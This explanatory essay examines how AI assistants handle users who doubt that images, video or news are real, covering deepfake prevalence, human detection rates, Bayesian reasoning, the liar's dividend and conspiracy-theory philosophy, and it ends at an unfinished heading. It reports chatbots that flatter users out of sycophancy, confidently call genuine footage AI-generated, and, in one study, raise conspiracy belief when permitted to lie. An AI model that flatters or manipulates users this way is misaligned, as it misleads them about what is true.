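# How AI Assistants Should Respond When Users Suspect That Everything Is Fabricated

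## What users suspect and what an assistant has to decide

People now ask AI assistants whether something is real, a question they once took to a search engine or a well-informed friend. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok will all try to answer. On the social network X, users can tag Grok under a post and ask it there. Some people are asking about a single clip, while others have stopped believing most of what they see.

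These questions arise from the spread of synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or text that AI has produced or altered. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, defines "synthetic content" in nearly the same way, as information that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in Zolynski's *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (2026), defines deepfakes more broadly, also including objects, places and events, provided the result would pass for authentic.

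Material can be false without being AI-generated. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that during the war that the US and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, X users passed off AI-generated videos, clips from older conflicts and video game footage as new footage of the war. Genuine material can also mislead when someone takes it out of context, as NIST points out. So whether something is AI-generated and whether it is true are separate questions, and a user who asks the first often wants an answer to the second.

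### Three kinds of suspicion

Single-item doubt is the suspicion that one image, clip or report is fake. People can also doubt a whole category or source, such as everything a certain channel posts, treating each item as suspect until they have evidence that it is genuine. Wholesale-fabrication belief is the belief that most or all of what one sees, in general or about some subject, is staged or generated. People who hold it have already decided that a given clip is fake, whereas people who doubt a category will still look at evidence that it is genuine.

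Three invented users serve as examples. Joan, who has a single-item doubt, asks an assistant whether a viral clip of a politician is real. Martin says that all the footage from a current war is AI-generated. He probably started with doubt about a category, perhaps with good reason, but his claim about "all" the footage is a wholesale-fabrication belief about one subject. Leah says that someone generates the news for her and that the people around her are actors. Her belief is not limited to one subject, and it includes people she can touch.

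A public case similar to Joan's arose in March 2026, when rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Users pointed to a frame of a speech in which he seemed to have six fingers. Netanyahu then posted a video from a café, holding up a hand to the camera. *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), published by Euronews, reports that verification experts confirmed the clip was authentic and that the café posted its own pictures of the visit. Reuters verified the place and the date, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495*. Many users still decided that the video was fake, and Grok told some of them that it was, citing a coffee level that did not move. The Indian broadcaster NDTV found that when Netanyahu posted another clip, with the American ambassador, Grok told a user that it was "satirical AI-generated content".

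Martin's claim resembles one that spread in Sudan early in the civil war that began in 2023. Supporters of the army said that the rival commander, known as Hemedti, was dead and that every later sign of life was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that people attributed the videos of Hemedti to a stand-in, a twin, AI generation, and even humanoid robots. In a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports, 47.4% of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti made after his supposed death distrusted it or were unsure. Actual deepfakes were scarce in Sudanese feeds at the time. Mohamed attributes the disbelief largely to what people wanted to be true, but the evidence for motive is mostly indirect and comes from social media comments.

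Leah has gone from doubting footage to doubting people, and no case in the news closely matches hers. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), an analysis of comments on Sora, OpenAI's app for generated video, describes a milder version of that step, in which commenters often said they did not believe the other commenters were real. It is reasonable to wonder about that on a platform full of generated clips and possible bots, but doing so is far from deciding that one's neighbours are part of the deception.

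### What a chatbot has to go on

A chatbot is a program that uses a language model to reply to a user's messages. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The model can then write fluently but isn't yet a helpful assistant, so developers train it further, partly by having people compare possible answers and making the kind they prefer more likely. People mostly prefer clear, correct answers, but they also like to hear that they are right. This is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy.

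The model's built-in knowledge stops at a training date, often called the cutoff. For anything later it needs a search tool, which it may not have or may not use. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The version Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) shows that the cutoff was only part of the problem. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University that works with the review, asked ChatGPT the same question. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. Chatbots do not search for every query, because searching takes time and costs money. An automatic system decides when to search, and companies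 do not disclose how.

Without search, a model can end up treating evidence of the current date as fake. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access to Google's Gemini 3, tried to convince it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Karpathy offered news articles, images and Wikipedia entries, but the model called them AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways", according to his posts in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised. Before then, it would have reinforced the suspicions of a user in Martin's position.

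Searching does not always prevent mistakes either. When Israel and Iran exchanged strikes in June 2025, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) records several replies in which Grok drew on accurate reporting from CNN and other outlets and said the video appeared to be real. That reporting made it more likely that strikes had happened, but it was very little evidence that this video showed one.

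### Two errors, and why they pull against each other

An assistant can err by dismissing a justified doubt or by reinforcing an unfounded belief. If Joan's clip had been a deepfake, telling her "this looks authentic" would have been the first error. Telling her that a genuine clip is "clearly AI" would be the second, and it would also help any politician who wants real evidence dismissed.

Chatbots both accept fakes as real and dismiss real material as fake. In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutrally worded questions about circulating claims, and in five months it logged 39 major errors. In many of them a chatbot accepted a fake, such as an AI-generated picture of the window from which a Ryanair passenger was nearly sucked out. In at least one, a Gemini model said real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated,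 and it repeated this after Full Fact had published its correction. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes another case, in which Grok insisted that a real photograph of a fire in Glasgow was made with AI.

OpenAI objected that the trial used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that the questions linked to social media posts without supplying the image files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when Google retested them. These are reasonable doubts about how well the results apply to ordinary users. The results also include only a count of errors, not an error rate. The charity mostly asked about claims it was about to debunk, so chatbots had many chances to accept a fake and few to reject something genuine. The mix of errors is therefore weak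 evidence of which kind is more common in general.

A developer embarrassed by a chatbot that vouched for fakes can tune it to raise the alarm sooner, but it will then also flag more genuine clips as fake. Inconsistent answers don't avoid this trade-off, because a chatbot that gives them can make either error. In June 2025, hundreds of X users asked Grok about one AI-generated video of a bombed airport, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that the replies varied "sometimes minute to minute".

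The errors also depend on who is asking. An assistant can fairly tell Joan that convincing fakes are everywhere now, but Leah may hear the same sentence as confirmation. A single reply to Martin can make both errors, because his claim mixes something true (there are fakes of this war) with something false (there is nothing else). An assistant that tells him the footage is real dismisses the fakes he has seen, and one that praises his vigilance endorses the false part of his claim.

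An assistant can sound sober and still be wrong. When Wired asked about Maduro, Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered that any "sensational claims" probably came from misinformation. The answer sounded like a debunking, but the event was real. CJR worries that confident mistakes like this will persuade users that somebody has manipulated them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with chatbots do change beliefs, and that chatbots with permission to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as they could lower it.

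### How much one clue is worth

Suppose Joan has noticed something odd in her clip, say a smeared hand. How far should that move her, or the assistant? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the clue is if the claim is true than if it is false. If 1 clip in 10 of this kind is fake, the odds that Joan's clip is fake start at 1:9. If smeared hands are three times as common in fakes as in genuine clips, seeing them multiplies those odds by three, giving 3:9, or a probability of 25%.

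Counting clips gives the same result. Of 100 clips, 10 are fake and 90 are genuine. If the smear appears in 6 of the fakes (60%) and 18 of the genuine clips (20%), then 6 of the 24 clips with the smear are fake. Even with this seemingly damning clue, a clip is three times as likely to be genuine as fake.

Among the same hundred clips, an assistant that calls every smeared clip fake catches 6 of the 10 fakes but mislabels 18 genuine clips. Calling every clip genuine avoids those 18 mistakes but misses all 10 fakes. Only better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. Instead of choosing between "real" and "fake", the assistant can tell Joan that the clip is probably genuine, that the hand is weak evidence, and what would settle the matter.

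The starting odds depend on the kind of clip and its source. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of what the charity checks is AI-generated, but fact-checkers select what looks dubious, so the figure doesn't show how common such material is in an ordinary feed. The likelihood ratio depends on how often genuine footage shows the oddity that raised suspicion. Netanyahu's sixth finger was a much weaker clue than it looked, because it appeared in poor copies of a real speech, where compression had distorted the light on his hand. More posts about the same frame also don't add evidence.

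Evidence from outside the clip can be far stronger. Suppose the clip shows Joan's politician visiting a shop, and the shop has posted its own pictures of the visit. If such pictures are thirty times as likely with a real visit as without one (a made-up figure, like the others), the odds of a fake drop from 3:9 to 3:270, or about 1%.

The arithmetic is harder to use in Leah's case. Her neighbours behave like neighbours, but she can reply that good actors would do the same. If so, the likelihood ratio is one, and their behaviour is not evidence for or against her suspicion. The conclusion then depends entirely on the starting odds, meaning how likely it was in the first place that somebody would hire a street full of actors to fool her.

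### Conspiracy theories and the belief that everything is fabricated

Much of the research that bears on Martin and Leah is about conspiracy theories, which match their cases only partly. Costello and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as the claim that two or more actors have secretly coordinated to bring something about, in a matter of public interest that the public doesn't know about. The researcher Benjamin Dow adds, in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form*, that the plotters are powerful and mean harm.

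A theory can fit either definition and still be true. President Nixon's aides did conspire to cover up the Watergate burglary. For forty years, in the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis and hid this from them. In 2025 the research group Citizen Lab uncovered an Israeli-backed campaign that spread AI-made videos urging people in Iran to overthrow their rulers (Citizen Lab, *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video*, 2026). An assistant that dismissed every claim of a secret plot would have been wrong about all three.

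It would rarely have been wrong, though. Costello and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then ran each one through an automated fact-check with web access, which rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. In Dow's view, the trouble starts when a person will accept no explanation except a secret plot and treats contrary evidence as further proof of it.

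Someone can believe in wholesale fabrication without believing in a plot. Martin may think that thousands of unconnected people fake war footage for clicks, and he could point to a real case. In the first days of the Iran war, Nikita Bier, an executive at X, said the company had found one man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-generated war videos, RTÉ reported. People who believe a conspiracy theory also usually share some common ground with everyone else. Someone who thinks the September 11 attacks were an inside job still accepts that the towers fell, and argues from the footage, the engineering reports and the official timeline, which an assistant can use too. If Martin thinks every video of the war is generated, no video can serve as evidence against him, so the assistant has to look for something he still trusts, such as a relative who lives there. Leah may not trust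 any source like that. Her belief does involve a plot, but she thinks it is meant to deceive her, whereas most conspiracy theories describe a deception of the public, and she receives the assistant's own reply as one more piece of text on a screen.

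## How much doubt about images, video and text is justified

The calculation for Joan's clip assumed that 1 in 10 clips of its kind is fake, but that figure was invented. No single real figure can replace it, because the share of fakes varies so much by platform, subject and day. There are, however, estimates for some of these cases, and tests of how well people can recognize fakes.

### How common synthetic media is

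*Measured from the feed* (2026) puts the number of AI videos generated at no less than 6.2 billion a year, or about 17 million a day. Most of that total comes from the providers' own published counts, and one tool, Grok Imagine, accounts for 3.8 billion. The total includes every video made, so a clip that its maker deletes after one look counts as much as one with ten million views.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) comes closer to what users actually see. It reports on the top 30 results of searches run on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in mid-2025. About 25% of the TikTok results contained synthetic images or video, against about 5% on Instagram, and more than 80% of this material looked photorealistic. In one round of TikTok searches, a third of the synthetic posts also contained ordinary footage, so they could not be classed simply as AI-generated or real.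 The searches used chosen hashtags, so the shares in a user's feed may differ. Today's shares may well be higher because video generators have improved since.

The evidence is thinner for news events. In June 2025 the American fact-checking site PolitiFact wrote that old or mislabelled footage had historically been more prominent than AI imagery in breaking news. The Israel-Iran war that month marked a change. Emmanuelle Saliba of the forensics company GetReal told BBC Verify that it was the first conflict in which she had seen people use generative AI at scale. By the 2026 war, a good deal of material was also partly real and partly AI-generated. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes authentic photographs that people had "enhanced" with AI, making small changes that could alter the story. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*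 includes a clip that combines real footage of Netanyahu with an AI-generated voice speaking Farsi, a language he doesn't speak.

So Martin is right that there are a lot of fakes of this war, but none of these sources measures what share of the footage is fake.

Some kinds of clip deserve suspicion from the start. Lead Stories' *Fight FAKE Robots Turning Your Feed Into An Arena* (2026) found that many ten-second videos of robots fighting in an arena were AI-generated, and several were labeled as such. It is sensible to assume that the next robot battle is probably synthetic, but it would be a mistake to assume the same about a flood that a local broadcaster filmed and dated, even though both clips may appear in the same feed.

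### How well people can tell

In older tests, people did only slightly better than guessing when they tried to tell fakes from real material. A meta-analysis of 56 papers by Diel and colleagues (2024) put average accuracy at about 55%, with a margin of error that included 50%. Those papers tested fakes from generators that are now obsolete.

In the best recent test of video, *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues recruited 973 American adults in November 2025. The researchers made clips of everyday scenes with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, and matched each one with human-made footage of the same topic. Every participant watched 18 clips without sound, half of them AI-generated, and judged whether each one was AI-generated. Participants were right about 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the human-made ones, or 62.5% overall.

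An average like that hides large differences between kinds of fake. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people judged clips made in three ways. They recognised 79% of the videos that a tool had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a written description. Since they also called 36% of the real footage AI, they could barely tell the text-generated clips from real ones. They had particular trouble with nature scenes, which they often took for AI. By contrast, the 80 people who took the test for *FakeParts* (2025), which included many partly altered videos, scored 75.3%, helped by clips with obvious changes of style.

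AI-generated still images and text are no easier to detect. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reviews recent tests on text, images and a mix of media that included audio, and describes performance as only slightly better than guessing. This matters less for text than it seems to, because anyone could always type a false sentence, so a paragraph was never evidence of its own truth in the way people have taken a photograph to be.

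If Joan watches the clip and thinks it looks fake, her impression is only weak evidence that it is. In the test by Xue and colleagues, people judged 61.5% of the AI clips and 36.5% of the human-made ones to be AI, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Her impression would therefore raise the probability that the clip is fake from 5% to about 8%, or from 25% to about 36%, depending on how common fakes are among clips of this kind. In both cases the clip is still more likely genuine than not. An impression that the clip looks real is just as weak, and would lower a probability of 25% to about 17%.

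Some viewers may do better than that, but it is hard for them to know whether they do. The most accurate quarter of participants got 82% right and expected 64%, while the least accurate quarter got 45% right and expected 59%. Some of this gap between actual and expected scores is luck, because with 18 clips each, chance alone would spread people's scores almost as widely. Still, when people compared themselves with other Americans, they placed themselves about 13 percentile points too high on average. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* suggests that such confidence would last because people remember the fakes they caught and mostly don't notice the ones that fooled them.

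Outside the laboratory, people often don't judge by appearance. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted an AI-generated recording in which the Sudanese army chief, al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Mohamed found that most commenters rightly distrusted it, but only about 10% of the comments mentioned AI. The rest mostly objected to the source or to a story that didn't fit the commenter's politics.

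### Discernment and response bias

A person may catch more fakes because they are better at telling real items from fake ones, which is called discernment, or because they lean towards answering "fake" whatever the item. A general leaning towards either answer, "fake" or "real", is called response bias. The percentage of fakes caught doesn't show which of these is the reason.

Suppose someone looks at 100 fakes and 100 real items and flags 60 of the fakes and 20 of the real ones as fake. A general warning about deepfakes then makes them more suspicious, and they flag 80 fakes and 40 real items. They still judge 140 of the 200 items correctly, because they catch 20 more fakes but also wrongly flag 20 more real items.

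Psychologists measure discernment with a number called d-prime. Imagine that each item gives the viewer an impression of fakeness, from faint to strong. Impressions of real items form one bell curve and impressions of fakes form another, shifted upwards. The viewer sets a threshold and flags everything above it. D-prime is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), and one can work it out from the two flagging rates:

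d-prime = z(share of fakes flagged) − z(share of real items flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Before the warning, d-prime is z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. After the warning, it is z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.84 + 0.25, which is the same, so only the threshold has moved. Useful training would move the curves apart. If the person learned to flag 80 fakes and still only 20 real items, d-prime would rise to about 1.7.

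The difference matters more in a feed than in a test because most items in a feed are usually real. The last two columns apply the same rates to 1,000 items, 50 of them fake.

| | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | d-prime | Fakes caught (of 50) | Real items rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 30 | 190 |
| After a general warning | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | 40 | 380 |
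| After useful training | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 40 | 190 |

In this feed, the warning leads people to catch 10 more fakes but also to reject 190 more real items. If a quarter of the feed were fake, they would catch 50 more fakes and reject 150 more real items. Martin has set his threshold for calling something fake so low that he will never fall for a fake video of the war, but he also rejects all the real ones.

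Participants in the test by Xue and colleagues had a d-prime of 0.66 and almost no response bias, but the researchers had asked them to judge each clip. Someone scrolling through a feed may not think about whether a clip is real, and would then accept nearly everything.

### What warnings do to trust in real material

Several experiments suggest that the general warning in the example is realistic. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which some people read a warning about deepfakes before watching political videos. The warning made them more likely to call a video fake, even when it was real, and did not make them better at spotting the manipulated videos.

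Deepfakes can have a similar effect even without a warning. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions fooled few viewers but left more of them unsure, and the unsure viewers trusted news on social media less. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reported that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones. This short conference paper deserves less weight than a full study, but it used the kind of video people see now, while the Obama clip looks dated.

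*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in true statements as well as false ones.

One can fairly reply that a drop in belief in both true and false statements does not prove that discernment stayed the same. False statements may have lost more belief than true ones, in which case the tips helped. Some people may also start out too trusting, so that a little extra doubt corrects an error. And the two mistakes aren't always equally harmful. Doubting a real video of a cat does no harm, but believing a fake evacuation order could. These replies are strongest for someone like Joan, on a platform where fakes are common, and they don't support warning Leah.

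It would be better to teach people to tell real material from fake, but this is difficult. Even telling people how they scored can lower their confidence without making them more accurate, according to earlier research that Xue and colleagues cite. An assistant that says "anything could be fake these days" is giving a general warning. If it says instead that a clip first appeared in 2020, in another city, it gives the user a reason to doubt that clip without casting doubt on others.

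### The liar's dividend

Too much doubt also benefits people who want to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. Once people learn that anyone can fabricate a video, they start to doubt real videos too, so someone who appears in an embarrassing one can dismiss it as fake without having to make a deepfake. Chesney and Citron warned that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes.

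*«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), an article on the Greek site Techblog (Vlachakis, 2026), describes a lawsuit over a fatal crash in which Tesla's lawyers suggested in 2023 that filmed remarks by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The remarks had been on YouTube for years. The lawyers argued that famous people are frequent targets of deepfakes, but offered no evidence that this recording was one. The judge called their argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

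In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether the tactic works on voters, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Most read about it, while some watched the video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or claimed the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in the other, he or she blamed political opponents. The researchers wrote these rebuttals themselves and told the participants so afterwards.

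When the scandal was reported in text, both versions of the rebuttal raised support for the politician. Appealing to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. These effects are modest, but they came from a single short statement. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal without a rebuttal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read one. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party.

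The same claims mostly failed against video. Two experiments tested both versions on video scandals, and three of the four comparisons showed no gain. In the fourth, from the November 2022 experiment, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people think video is harder to fake. They also say their comparison is flawed, because the politician only had to deny the story after a text report but had to claim the video was a deepfake after a video report, which is harder to believe.

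The video result now calls for the most caution because the experiments ended before tools such as Sora and Veo existed. Awareness of deepfakes was already growing during the experiments, with the share of participants who had not heard of them falling from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in November 2022. Voters today have better reason to find the claim "that video is AI" plausible. Video probably offers less protection now than it did then, but the experiments cannot show whether it does.

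They do temper the idea in other ways. One experiment compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over the plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps politicians have always benefited from denial, and fakes have only given them a new way to word it. The claims also didn't lower people's trust in the media, compared with no response. They reduced belief in the scandal only when the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, in which case belief fell from 44% to about 35%. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the dividend.

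### Real footage that people called fake

On 1 September 2025 a video spread of someone throwing a black bag out of an upstairs window of the White House. An official told Time that a contractor had been doing "regular maintenance" while the president was away. Hours later Donald Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated" and that the windows don't open (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). He added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI" (Smith, 2025, in Fortune). The incident was minor, and Trump may not have known what the staff had said, but his remark about blaming AI describes the liar's dividend exactly. Kellman (2025), in *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*, took it as an endorsement of the practice.

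In the Netanyahu rumours of March 2026, by contrast, he was the one trying to prove that a video, filmed in a café, was genuine. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, counts more than 218,000 posts with the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" in nine days. She also shows how reasonable and unreasonable doubt reinforced each other. A video of him lying in rubble showed signs of AI, including a rescue worker who vanished, and a fabricated screenshot of a post from his office was also circulating. People who had seen those had some cause to be wary of the café video, but their specific objections to it were wrong. Some said that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, but researchers at Northwestern University found that it showed 2026. The beams and shelves matched a video that the café's designers had posted the previous September.

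In the third case, nobody stood to gain from the doubt. After a landslide at Mount Maunganui in New Zealand in January 2026, commenters under a BBC clip on TikTok said the footage was AI-generated. One of them reasoned that the people in it were not looking or running, which is a poor clue, since plenty of people in real disasters stand still. The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, reports that locals corrected the commenters, including one local whose family had just left the landslide zone. An early commenter who had declared in capitals that the video was AI later apologised. This was doubt about a single item, and it gave way to evidence.

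### How many people doubt what they see

The largest survey of 2026, the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Trust in news fell in 29 of those markets and is now 37% overall, the lowest since the series began in 2015, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. In the United States it is 25%. The survey also found that 62% of all respondents worry about fake news, according to Africa Eco News' *Global trust in news falls to lowest level since 2015*, and that 65% of Americans are concerned about what is real or fake on the internet, according to EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach*.

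AI is not the only cause of this distrust, which was already high before the current tools arrived. In experiments that Schiff and colleagues ran in 2021 and 2022, only 23% to 33% of the participants who saw no claim of misinformation said they trusted the media. We also can't tell from the survey figures how many people doubt as much as Martin does, because he and Joan would both say they are concerned about what is real online.

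## How doubt about one item becomes a belief that everything is fake

Joan and Martin may give a pollster the same answer, but they would react differently to the same correction. If a broadcaster confirms that it filmed a clip, Joan will probably believe the broadcaster, while Martin may conclude that it is involved in the faking. The difference depends partly on which sources each trusts, and perhaps also on what Martin wants to be true, though researchers disagree about how much wishes matter.

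### When a denial carries no information

How much a broadcaster's word should count depends on how likely it would be to vouch for the clip if the clip were fake. Suppose an honest broadcaster vouches for 95% of genuine clips and, by mistake, for 5% of fakes, while a dishonest one vouches for everything. If h is the probability, in the viewer's opinion, that the broadcaster is honest, the likelihood ratio for the claim that the clip is fake is

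likelihood ratio = (0.05h + 1 − h) / (0.95h + 1 − h)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the broadcaster would vouch for a fake, and the bottom is the chance that it would vouch for a genuine clip. Joan and Martin both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they differ in how much they trust the broadcaster. Joan is 90% sure that it is honest, so her ratio is about 0.15. If she gave the clip a 25% chance of being fake, she should now give it about 5%. Martin thinks there is only a 10% chance that the broadcaster is honest, so his ratio is 0.91, and its vouching gives him almost no evidence. He was 90% sure that the clip was fake and should now be 89% sure.

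The broadcaster's statement also changes how much Martin trusts the broadcaster. Suppose that before the statement, he was already 90% sure the footage was fake and gave the broadcaster a 50% chance of being honest. He would expect an honest broadcaster to admit that the footage was fake, so when the broadcaster vouches for it, he has reason to think the broadcaster is dishonest. By the same arithmetic, his belief that the footage is fake drops only from 90% to 83%, but his trust in the broadcaster drops from 50% to 12%.

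He may judge the other sources separately and give each an even chance of being honest. But if he thinks all the sources belong to one camp that is either honest or dishonest as a whole, he gives the second source only a 12% chance of being honest before he has heard anything from it.

| Sources that have vouched for the footage | Belief that it is fake, if he judges sources separately | Belief that it is fake, if he sees one camp |
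|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 72% | 83% |
| 3 | 58% | 83% |
| 4 | 43% | 83% |

Martin would think the footage is probably real if four sources he saw as separate confirmed it. If he sees them all as one camp, confirmations after the first don't make him any more confident. He is sometimes right to group them. If four outlets all run the same news agency's footage and rely on the agency's word, their four confirmations provide little more evidence than one.

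Philosophers have described the same effect without numbers. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, points out that anyone who believes in a plot should expect the plotters to plant misleading evidence, and so has a reason to discount some of the apparent evidence against it. Cardiff University's *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* goes further and argues that believing in a plot rationally commits a person to treating evidence against it as faked.

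A denial can even strengthen the suspicion. Suppose Martin thinks a government would issue a denial 90% of the time if the footage were fake, but only 60% of the time if it were genuine, because then it would have nothing to hide. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the denial raises his belief that the footage is fake from 90% to 93%. But by Bayes' rule, if a denial raises his belief, silence must lower it, in this example to 69%. If Martin would also take silence as a sign of guilt, he is no longer weighing evidence, because he has decided in advance that every outcome will confirm his belief. His belief is then self-sealing, meaning that he treats evidence against it as further evidence of the plot.

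Napolitano argues that it is never rational to hold a belief about a plot in such a way that no ordinary evidence could change it. In a milder case she describes, someone who believes that drug companies are hiding the power of acupuncture could still change their mind if acupuncture failed to cure their flu, or if the source that first convinced them turned out to be unreliable. Neither discovery depends on the word of anyone in the supposed plot.

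### How the plot grows

The best-known account of where such a belief leads is *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), by the American philosopher Brian Keeley. It begins with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for which a court convicted Timothy McVeigh. Some people found details that the official account left unexplained, such as early reports that the federal firearms agency had received a warning. They inferred that some of the agency's agents had known about the plot, failed to stop it, and covered up their failure.

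This theory seems strong because it explains everything the official account does, plus the details that account leaves unexplained. Keeley replies that a good theory shouldn't explain all the data, because some of the data are wrong. For example, Netanyahu's supposed sixth finger did not exist, so a theory that explained it by calling the speech a deepfake would have been explaining a mistake.

At first the theory involves only a few agents and their superiors. But the FBI investigated the bombing and reported no such cover-up, so a believer has to conclude that its investigators were part of the plot too. The believer must also assume that reporters who looked into the case found the truth and kept quiet. Each failed attempt to confirm the theory adds people to the plot, and Keeley argues that each addition makes the theory less believable.

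Keeley thinks the main problem with such theories is how much distrust they come to require. Almost nobody has personally checked that gold is an element or that a distant war is taking place. People know such things through laboratories, newspapers and public agencies, so someone who dismisses all of these loses the grounds for believing almost anything, including the details that started the suspicion. Keeley's example is Holocaust denial. If a plot could fake that much evidence, a denier has no good reason to believe that the Second World War happened at all. Many critics object instead that such theories are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. Keeley thinks falsifiability is a fair demand in physics but not here, because conspirators try to hide what they do. Investigators who had insisted on it would have dropped Watergate too early.

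A user named Martin might begin by doubting one clip of a damaged street because it looks wrong. When a broadcaster vouches for the clip, he distrusts the broadcaster too. Then a satellite company publishes pictures of the same damage, and he has to distrust the company as well or give up his original suspicion.

Most philosophers who work on conspiracy theories are wary of turning Keeley's argument into a general rule. They hold that people should judge each theory on its own evidence, a position called particularism. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) object to how particularists frame the debate, but accept that most philosophers have converged on this position. In *Treating Conspiracy Theories Seriously*, Dentith (2016) counts Keeley as a particularist, and Keeley concedes that no set of criteria separates good conspiracy theories from bad ones in advance.

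One reply to Keeley, noted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020), is that only theories about a plot with pervasive influence over public institutions require such widespread distrust. Another is that a plot need not draw in more people. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross (2022) sketches a version of the Oklahoma theory in which a few agents fool the FBI and the press, so nobody else has to join. Kurtis Hagen, a philosopher who defends particularism, questions whether the absence of confessions is strong evidence against a plot. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), he observes that people do sometimes confess to famous plots. E. Howard Hunt, a Watergate conspirator, made a deathbed "confession" about the Kennedy assassination, but it settled nothing because outsiders can rarely tell a true confession from a false one.

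These replies work well for limited claims. If someone suspects that an army staged one video, the plot could involve only a few people, and an assistant has to look at the evidence for that video. The replies don't help Martin much, because faking all the footage of a war would involve every institution that reports on it. They help Leah even less, because everyone she meets would have to be part of the plot.

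The dispute is partly about words. Thorpe and Kallestrup argue in *Genuine Generalism* that the two sides mean different things by "conspiracy theory" and that each is right in its own sense. Napolitano uses the term for a way of holding a belief, so two people can accept the same story about a plot while only one of them is irrational. This distinction is useful for an assistant, which has to respond to how Martin treats evidence as well as to what he claims.

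### Would somebody have talked?

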